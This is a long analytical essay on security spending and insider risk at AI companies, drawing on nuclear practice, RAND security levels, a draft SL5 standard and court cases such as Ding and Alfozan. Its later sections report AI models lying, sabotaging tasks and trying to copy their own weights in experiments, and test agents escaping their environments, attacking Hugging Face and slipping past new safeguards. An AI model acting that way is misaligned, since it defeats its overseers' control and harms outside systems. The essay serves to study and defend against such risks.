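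Liability leaves the choice of security measures to the company, which usually knows its own systems best. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, however much harm a theft does. If the company in the example were worth $4 billion, it would spend $180 million on security, which would leave a 5 per cent risk of theft, twice the level that is best for society. Victims would also have to prove where the stolen secret came from, and they may not know that a theft took place.

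Subsidies avoid the problem of bankruptcy because the government pays in advance. To get the company to voluntarily spend $380 million on security, the government would have to pay 15 of every 16 dollars, or about $356 million. It would also have to check that the company did not label ordinary costs as security. Subsidies made sense for poor Russian sites in the 1990s, but their funding depends on the donor's continued interest. When that interest fades, the site has to find the money for maintenance itself.

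Separate security budgets solve a narrower problem. Russian nuclear sites have to pay for security from general funds, which Bunn says gives them "every incentive to cut where possible". A company could help protect security spending in years without incidents by setting the security budget separately and preventing product teams from using it to meet a deadline. But the board still decides the size of the budget, and if it considers only the company's own losses, it will protect $80 million rather than $380 million.

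Another remedy, which Bunn and Harrell recommend, is to make agencies pay the full cost of guarding any weapons-usable material their sites use. In the United States, high security costs have led managers to get rid of such material wherever they could. Yet experts from about half the countries in the survey said their countries' rules gave operators no reason to do this, or even gave them reasons to keep the material.

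### The case against spending more

Governments can also demand too much security spending. If a regulator forces the company to spend $380 million because it thinks a theft would cost society $16 billion, but the true figure is only $1 billion, the policy wastes $225 million. This is a serious risk in nuclear security, where John Mueller and others think officials exaggerate the threat. Even if the $16 billion figure is right, returns fall as spending rises. Another $400 million would cut the risk from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent and prevent only $200 million of expected harm.

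The example gives managers a modest reason to err towards spending more when the probability is uncertain. If they assume a starting risk of 50 per cent and the truth is 12.5 per cent, they spend $80 million when $30 million would have been best. This costs the company $25 million on average, half as much as the opposite mistake. But that figure includes only money, not delays to useful work or the strain that extra rules put on staff's patience.

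Gordon and Loeb also show that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend money. If many people already know that a company plans to sell a division, stopping every possible leak may cost more than the secret is worth, and the company may do better to spend the money protecting information that is only moderately exposed.

Some funding increases after an incident should be temporary. Removing uranium from a research reactor is a one-off cost, and the budget for it should fall when the job is done. Guards, repairs and tests need continued funding. To tell whether it has become complacent, a government should therefore check whether it is still paying for these, even if total spending has fallen for good reasons.

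## What protecting model weights would ask of staff, and what carries over from nuclear practice

An AI company can buy part of the protection for its model weights, such as guarded data centres and better encryption, but the rest depends on how its staff work. Two RAND reports and a draft industry standard describe what would have to change. All three rely mainly on expert judgement, because no company had reached the highest security level when they were published.

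### What each level asks of staff

RAND does not require SL2 to stop insiders, although it counts them among the biggest risks at that level. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still lose its weights to an employee with permission to access them.

From SL3 upwards, the company also has to defend against its own employees, and one of the most important steps is to give fewer of them access to the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one tries that year is about 10 per cent if 1,000 people have access and 0.3 per cent if 30 do. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service that learned who the 30 were would concentrate on them.

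The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about cutting the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to around the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. A restricted interface can ease the conflict, since most work with a model doesn't require reading the weights file. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model answers medical questions can send them to a program that returns only the answers, which lets her do her job without being able to take the weights.

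Experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Only two of RAND's 32 interviewees specialised in insider threats, so the advice about staff may be less well supported than the technical advice.

A thief may not need the weights if they can steal the research ideas that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these ideas. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Such ideas are also much easier to steal than weights, because a rival can pick one up from a few lines of code, a laptop screen on a train or a conversation at a conference.

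Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle. If each person knows only what their work requires, one disloyal or careless employee can't reveal everything. At the second level, staff informally share information only with the teams that need it. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

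| Level | Staff measures to protect weights | Staff measures to protect research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Regular training, drills to find people who ignore the rules, limits on remote work | Exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, an insider programme | Screening of new staff, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
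| SL4 | Occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications |
| SL5 | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for people who handle sensitive material | Government-style clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The higher levels reach well into people's private lives. Even the compulsory holidays that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list at the fourth level are a security measure, because some wrongdoing is discovered only when the person hiding it is away.

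*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into draft rules. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the result.

The draft sorts every job into one of five tiers, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company also interviews employees in the top two tiers and their referees. Staff in the third tier must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth must also give notice of their travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only fifth-tier staff may enter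 the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

The company rescreens people in the bottom tier every 18 months and those in the top tier every 13, much more often than the five-year interval that some convicted American spies had hoped to exploit. But a private company can't search government intelligence files, and the adversary in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against it. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later draft of the same rule, gives companies a choice between a formal partnership with the government, which would provide the strongest assurance but might need new law, and running the five tiers on their own.

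### What the companies have promised

Companies' promises about insiders are weaker than these standards. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to use SL2 protections for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insiders, so neither did this plan, although DeepMind recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Nevo reads OpenAI's framework as committing the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical attacks significantly more likely.

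Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and was arguing for a government programme, so he had reason to stress the gaps. His comparison is best read as a record of what the two companies had promised by mid-2025, and DeepMind revised its framework later that year.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The standard had included protection against employees who tried to steal the model weights. Days before first applying it, the company excluded what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can obtain, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that outsiders couldn't tell whether the exclusion covered a handful of employees, which would still leave the company guarding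 against nearly all its staff, or several hundred, which would exempt most of the people who could plausibly carry out the theft.

Anthropic still had defences against such people under the new wording. When it put the standard into effect, it announced that it would require two people to approve access to the weights and would limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Both measures would hinder an insider, but a company can drop such measures more easily than it can drop a published promise to stop a particular kind of thief.

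In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. The argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change makes safeguards depend on the company's position in the commercial race, whereas the IAEA wants security to override operational demands.

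Outside estimates of what companies have achieved are rough, and neither of the two described here comes from an audit. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk from that May, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were far behind. She based this on her impression from working with the companies. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 does not allow, so a few companies may have had more left to do than her estimate implies. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already have the basic measures for protecting ideas, which correspond to the first two levels.

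### Which nuclear practices transfer

The two-person rule transfers well, because software can refuse to copy the weights until a second person approves. However, programs use the weights far more often than people do. A program might load a model thousands of times a day, so two employees can't approve every load, but they can approve the program before it first runs. The SL5 draft requires companies to test and digitally sign all code that runs in the systems with direct access to protected weights.

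This moves the burden to the person who checks the code. Someone who approves fifty harmless requests a week will probably start to skim them, much as people searching for rare targets give up too soon. The rule also fails if a single administrator can switch it off, so switching it off should also require a second person.

Nuclear vetting practices carry over only in part to AI companies. Nevo thinks that proper screening may need changes to employment law, and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. Even with such a law, AI companies would find vetting harder than nuclear plants do, because they employ many foreign nationals, whose records abroad are difficult to check. Their staff also change employers often, and California, home to several of the leading companies, bars most agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave an AI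 company lose access to the weights, just as technicians who leave a nuclear plant lose access to the uranium, but they take the ideas to their next job.

AI companies could easily write a design basis threat, because RAND's levels already describe the attackers that a company should be able to stop, including their approximate numbers and budget. But AI companies lack a regulator that sets the threat and checks whether they can defeat it, so each company chooses which attackers to defend against and can change that choice later. Bunn and colleagues want every nuclear site to protect against at least one well-placed insider, the kind of person Anthropic excluded in 2025. A nuclear operator could not make that change alone if its regulator had included such an insider in the stated threat.

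Performance tests may work even better at AI companies than at nuclear plants, because a mock thief can try to smuggle out a dummy file every week without using weapons or disrupting anyone's work. Under RAND's SL3, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tests the defences against insiders. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and military hackers attack important AI systems every three months, sometimes starting with an employee's login, and that companies be required to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

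Frequent tests also produce useful statistics, which nuclear plants rarely get. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10 attempts of that kind would succeed. If 300 fail, the figure is 1 in 100. This applies only to the methods the testers tried, and a real thief will look for others. The test schedule must stay secret from anyone whose bonus depends on the results, or they may cheat, as happened at Y-12.

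AI companies would do better to copy incident sharing from nuclear safety than from nuclear security, which never built a good system for it. They have some advantages, since only a few developers lead the field, many use the same chips and cloud services, and they can install a software fix much faster than a plant can replace a fence. But they compete for customers and investors, and a company that admits to a theft may lose both. Nevo recommends formal channels for sharing threats between companies and the government, with faster security clearances so that intelligence agencies can warn key staff. This would spread warnings, but nuclear safety also has inspectors who check whether each plant has acted on them.

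Material accounting transfers least well, because nothing goes missing when weights are copied. RAND's SL2 includes tracking copies of the weights across a company's networks, but a thief's copy won't be on the list. It is more useful to measure what leaves the system, as a radiation monitor does at the exit of a nuclear site. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the secure system can send out at most 1 gigabyte a day, copying them over the network would take about five and a half years.

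The SL5 draft includes a physical limit of this kind, intended to work even if the other defences fail. RAND's experts argued over whether such limits are practical, since legitimate users also need to send data out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge a large drawback, which is that companies training one model across several distant sites might have to move data between them on encrypted drives. The limit also would not protect research ideas, because a few lines of code would pass through in a fraction of a second.

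Some AI models inside these organisations now work with nearly as much freedom as an employee. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose that US government agencies treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as insiders. Agencies would test each model for harmful behaviour, monitor it continuously, and limit the damage it could do if those safeguards failed. In experiments, models have lied, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that this may not happen in real use. They overstate the similarity when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A model has no debts or family for a spy to exploit, and an agency can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations, which it can't do with an employee. However, a flaw in a model is present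 in every copy. The comparison is most useful for access, because an AI agent, like a new recruit, should be able to open only the files its task requires. The SL5 draft also counts misaligned models as a distinct insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to them.

### Los Alamos and Klaus Fuchs

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, shows how hard it is to decide how much research staff should know. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, considered compartmentalisation essential to security and imposed it at most of his sites. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to relax it at Los Alamos. The army fenced the site, censored the mail and restricted travel, but inside the fence scientists could discuss almost the whole problem, including at a weekly colloquium. Edward Condon, the associate director,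 still found the security rules too strict and resigned after about six weeks, partly because of them.

The openness probably sped up the work. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory concluded that its planned plutonium bomb would not work, because the material would start to react too early. It moved many staff to implosion, a design in which explosives squeeze the plutonium, and tested such a bomb a year later. People who already understood the wider problem could change jobs more easily.

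The physicist Richard Feynman later described a smaller example. Young army technicians at Los Alamos were doing calculations without knowing what they were for, and had taken nine months to finish three problems. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they began to invent better methods and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman led the group and was telling a good story, so he may have exaggerated the ninefold gain. The group had also reorganised its work, so knowing the purpose may explain only part of the improvement.

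Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, benefited from the same openness. He joined the laboratory in August 1944 to work on implosion, and in 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Spying is commonly estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

Stricter compartments would have limited what Fuchs learned, but they could not have kept implosion from him, because he worked on it. Two other spies at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also passed on information about implosion. Vetting failed as well. British officials had reports that Fuchs had been a communist in Germany, but they cleared him because they needed physicists, and the Americans relied on that clearance.

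The lesson for an AI company depends on whether it is protecting model weights or research ideas. The physicists at Los Alamos needed to share ideas, but they did not all need access to the plutonium. AI researchers can likewise discuss a model in detail without being able to copy its weights. A company can therefore restrict access to the weights quite tightly while hindering research only modestly, but restricting ideas would hinder research much more.

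An AI company also lacks the isolation that made openness at Los Alamos tolerable. The scientists there lived on a remote mesa, and many stayed until the end of the war. AI researchers often live near people who work for competitors, and may join one of those companies next year. Ideas they share freely inside the company are therefore less likely to stay there.

### What strict security costs

Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that the downsides would be large, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them. Those from intelligence agencies tended to see soundproof rooms and shielded buildings as essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were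 worth the money.

Strict compartments could delay a company's research by as much time as they save. Suppose that a leak would give a rival a year's progress, and that compartments would cut the chance of a leak this year from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. On average, they would preserve 2.4 months of the company's lead. If they also slowed its research by 20 per cent, it would lose 2.4 months over the same year and gain nothing overall. The compartments would be worth more if the idea could help someone build a weapon, because a leak would then do harm well beyond the lost lead.

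Strict rules also make it harder to recruit. Thiergart thinks hardly any leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and fewer still would want to live on the company's premises. If only one company imposed such rules, it would probably lose staff to companies that didn't. Rules that applied to every developer in a country would reduce this problem, but staff could still leave for foreign competitors or other industries.

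Security staff may also wrongly treat nationality as a sign of disloyalty. Thiergart argues that American companies depend on foreign talent and should welcome anyone willing to pass new, faster checks. But she informally estimated how many technical staff at one company were East Asian to show how many are not US citizens. Ancestry is a poor guide to citizenship, and neither is good evidence of disloyalty. At Los Alamos, a rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, who were born in New York.

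Suspicion can also cause the loss it is meant to prevent. In 1950 the United States took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. Nobody proved that he had spied. In 1955 the United States let him leave for China, where he became a leader of the country's missile programme.

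Secrecy can put people in danger too. Feynman also described the wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, where compartmentalisation had kept workers from learning that enriched uranium could start a chain reaction if they stored too much of it together. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed that they were storing it unsafely. Los Alamos then had to insist that the army let it explain the danger to the plant's staff.

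An employee at an AI company might discover that managers are ignoring a dangerous ability in a new model. To convince a regulator, she might have to show confidential test results. Many measures against spies would also work against her. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps" among these measures, in which a company plants misinformation. If it gives each person a slightly different version, it can trace a leak to its source, whether that person is a spy or a whistleblower.

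Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at the second level of their scale and most of the monitoring at higher levels, so a company that follows the scale should protect whistleblowers before it introduces most of the monitoring. The company could name the outside officials who may receive confidential safety evidence and state in its employment contracts that giving it to them is not a leak. It would also have to stop its insider-threat team from using access logs to find out who had contacted those officials.

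## What is known of security practice inside AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies protect their secrets comes from court cases, company statements and journalists, whose sources are often anonymous. A jury has weighed the evidence against a former Google engineer, but most of the complaints about OpenAI come from current and former staff who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

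### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job allowed him to read confidential files about the chips, machines and software in those centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 of these files to a personal account, after converting them to another format on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A few weeks after the uploads began, a young technology company in China offered him the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had also founded his own Chinese company, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company he founded.

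Google had many of the controls that security guidance recommends. It limited the files to staff whose work needed them, logged file transfers and trained all employees to protect trade secrets. Its software raised an alert if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. This list comes from prosecutors, who had little reason to dwell on gaps. To prove that the information was legally a trade secret, they had to show that Google took reasonable measures to protect it.

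On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him within six days. He said he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google didn't search his network history until it learned, around 29 December, that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. It then found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after they began.

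Google could probably have found the stolen files on 8 December, since it already logged file transfers. The delay mattered because the engineer later downloaded them to his own computer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, so that was after he had signed the statement. Many people who upload a work file to a personal account have an innocent reason, and a company can't treat them all as thieves, but searching one person's history takes little work once monitoring has detected an upload.

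A colleague also helped Ding, apparently without knowing about the theft. Camera footage showed someone else scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said the colleague was an intern. The intern may have thought it a harmless favour to a more senior engineer. Training on trade secrets might not have covered this, but a rule against using another person's badge would have.

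In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that the judge had thrown out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the theft, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and he must also pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

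Ding's theft of trade secrets is therefore proven, subject to the appeal, but it is not proven that he stole them for China. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, it is worrying that Google took so long to discover the theft.

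### Xuechen Li and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Elon Musk's company xAI filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models in July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. If xAI is right about the dates, it discovered the copying within about five weeks. OpenAI and Apple have also been in court over whether employees took confidential files to their new jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In such disputes, the suspected beneficiary is a rival company, and the accuser has a commercial interest in slowing that rival down.

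Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, faces a criminal charge. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Staff found it two days later. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that they found it during a routine check. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

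Two days is fast, but the recording may have gone on for much longer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors found recordings on his computer of dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations, made throughout September. If so, he had been recording for most of a month before anyone found a device.

Alfozan could enter the offices because he worked there. According to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, he also allegedly used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers. An engineer's work would rarely require this information. An assistant that can search all of a company's documents makes loose permissions more dangerous, because an insider no longer needs to know where to look.

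Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. His indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project, but in November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They then argued that some of the recordings might contain trade secrets. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that on 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though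 his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

| Case | Status | Access used | How it came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Theft proven, under appeal; espionage verdict overturned | Files he could read for his job | Monitoring caught a late upload; news of his Beijing pitch led to the rest | 19 months |
| Li, xAI | Alleged in a civil suit | Files he could reach at work | xAI's own investigation | About five weeks at most |
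| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged with eavesdropping; pleaded not guilty | Entry to the offices and an internal AI tool | Routine check of a room | Two days for the device; perhaps a month for the recording |

None of these cases is a proven theft of a leading model's weights. Ding stole secrets about the chips and software that train and run models. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, a Greek report based on the BBC's. A recorder could pick up research ideas and business plans, but not a model's weights.

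The best-known leaks of model weights happened after the developer had chosen to share the weights outside the company. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. A year later the French company Mistral said that an overenthusiastic employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed.

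### Warnings from staff at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had warned their managers for years that the company was too easy to steal from. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff about the breach that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, according to Fortune (2024), which reported no suspected link to a foreign government.

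Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, had written a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three anonymous people told Reuters that he shared it with some board members after the hack. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, but he thought the real reason was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may have concluded that taking security complaints to the board is risky.

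In the months before the incidents of summer 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) in the New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees, who remained anonymous, said OpenAI added no new security measures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

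The emails are stronger evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation would be, because the reporters saw the messages themselves. They also show commercial pressure in a particular decision, where a request for monitoring conflicted with a release date. It is less clear whether the monitoring would have prevented the attack, since large companies receive many warnings and reporters tend to pick out the ones that came true. But OpenAI has since concluded, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. It now monitors its leading models in most of the settings where people use them, including all internal uses in which a model can operate tools. This suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness.

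The November Reuters report covers a longer period. Five anonymous people said staff had raised concerns with top managers and the board, in some cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those staff afterwards thought managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They also said researchers often changed the company's internal tools, including its test environments, without anyone checking every change for security problems.

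The shared store was so large and complicated that some intruders may once have given up searching it. AI agents can now search that much material quickly. If the allegations are true, the lookups in the Alfozan case worked in much the same way. A company that relied on its own disorder for protection is now less protected, even if its rules have not changed.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made the commercial argument under his own name. He wrote of AI company leaders, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". He left before the summer, so he has no inside knowledge of how OpenAI responded to the incidents. He was also describing other people's motives, which he could only infer from their actions.

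People who talk to reporters are usually unhappy about something, and five sources can't show what most of OpenAI's staff think. The two news reports may also rely on some of the same employees. A confidential survey of all staff would be better evidence of the culture, especially if someone outside the company ran it.

Outside researchers describe a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into some of its internal systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove the point. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation said that his report of a serious flaw languished until he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company. He received $500 for the foundation.

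### How OpenAI replies

OpenAI rejects the suggestion that it neglects security. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She called protecting its technology, data and people "a matter of national importance", and said its recent actions showed that its security programme identifies risks and responds decisively. The company promised to keep strengthening its defences as threats change.

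OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work outside the shared code store, in separate stores with strict access controls. The shared store does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, nor does it contain model weights. The company also said that it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly. It described its approach under Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, as strong. It said that the hacker in the 2023 intrusion reached only message channels open to the whole company.

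Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI takes all security reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns and acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers found. He said the company keeps improving its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster".

Much of this is compatible with what the staff said. OpenAI could keep its weights locked away while leaving many research ideas in the shared code. A company that reviews its tools regularly now may not have done so before. The 2023 intruder could also have learned something valuable from channels open to everyone, because a message that everyone could read could still be sensitive. The main dispute is about whether managers listened. OpenAI could help settle it by publishing how many internal warnings it received in a year, how long it took to answer them, and how often it delayed a test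 or release as a result.

### Training staff to expect spies

OpenAI teaches its staff that spies may target them, according to people familiar with the training sessions who described them to the Wall Street Journal. In one scenario, an employee takes a child to a San Francisco playground and keeps meeting a friendly stranger who has also brought a child. The stranger asks about the employee's work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI used this scenario before agents arrested Alfozan, so the training was not simply a reaction to his case.

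Other warnings concern people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or use sex and romance to get close to an employee. In one story, a foreign spy operation sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. According to the people familiar with the training, the implication was that OpenAI staff could be targeted in the same way. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

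Employees at the sessions are also advised not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use screen covers on public transport so that other passengers can't read over their shoulders, and to wipe whiteboards clean in case a spy has recruited someone on the cleaning or kitchen staff. The company repeats these reminders on Slack, its messaging system. Experiments on security messages suggest that practical advice of this kind, which costs very little, helps more than a frightening story does.

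The stories differ from the cases that have reached court. Ding received a job offer and then started a company. Prosecutors say Alfozan's Saudi contact urged him to come home and work on AI there. An employee who has learned to watch for seduction may see nothing wrong with a flattering offer from a start-up, or with a colleague who has two employers. A scenario about being asked to scan somebody else's badge would also be useful.

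Training also can't do much about someone who has already decided to steal. Google's training covered protecting trade secrets, and Ding signed a code of conduct promising to protect them. The OpenAI sessions are better suited to honest employees who might say too much to a stranger. OpenAI could check whether the sessions work by having an actor approach a few employees.

Employees may also compare what they hear in training with what their managers do. If the company warns them about foreign spies at the playground but leaves sensitive code open to people who don't need it, some will conclude that the danger is not very serious. Nuclear guidance makes the same point about staff who see senior managers skip security checks.

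### How other AI companies compare

There are more public stories about OpenAI than about its competitors, but this does not show that it is the least secure. It is famous, many of its former employees are willing to talk, and its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their AI systems escaped test environments and attacked outside computers. They add that OpenAI has had the largest known number of worrying incidents. But a company that looks harder will find more, and OpenAI was still reviewing its past tests when they wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told them that its security seemed very bad but that its rivals were not much better.

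In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached message channels where employees discussed sensitive details of the company's models. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a milder description, saying that the data included some business contact details and a set of basic user account records. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic did not deny that Cathedral had reached the channels. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has tried to keep its research culture fairly open, both to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to new ideas.

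The best evidence on Google is the Ding indictment, which describes the controls that were supposed to prevent the theft. It covers Google as a whole and contains little about Google DeepMind, the division that develops its leading models. Its account of how Google discovered the theft is probably more reliable than an anonymous complaint, since prosecutors expected to defend it in court. But the indictment concerns a single employee, and Google may have changed its procedures since 2023.

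There is even less public evidence about Chinese developers. Several of the leading ones publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they have less reason to fear theft of the weights after release, but they still have research methods and unreleased models to protect. Chinese staff would take a much greater personal risk than Americans if they complained to foreign reporters, so an absence of stories about weak security in China is very poor evidence that security there is strong.

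### Whether the response after summer 2026 will last

OpenAI made several changes after the Hugging Face attack. In August one of its executives, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to an anonymous Reuters source. The same month, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed down to meet its own standards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had also begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities.

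In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of earlier activity then found other cases that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. It says it now trains its leading models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

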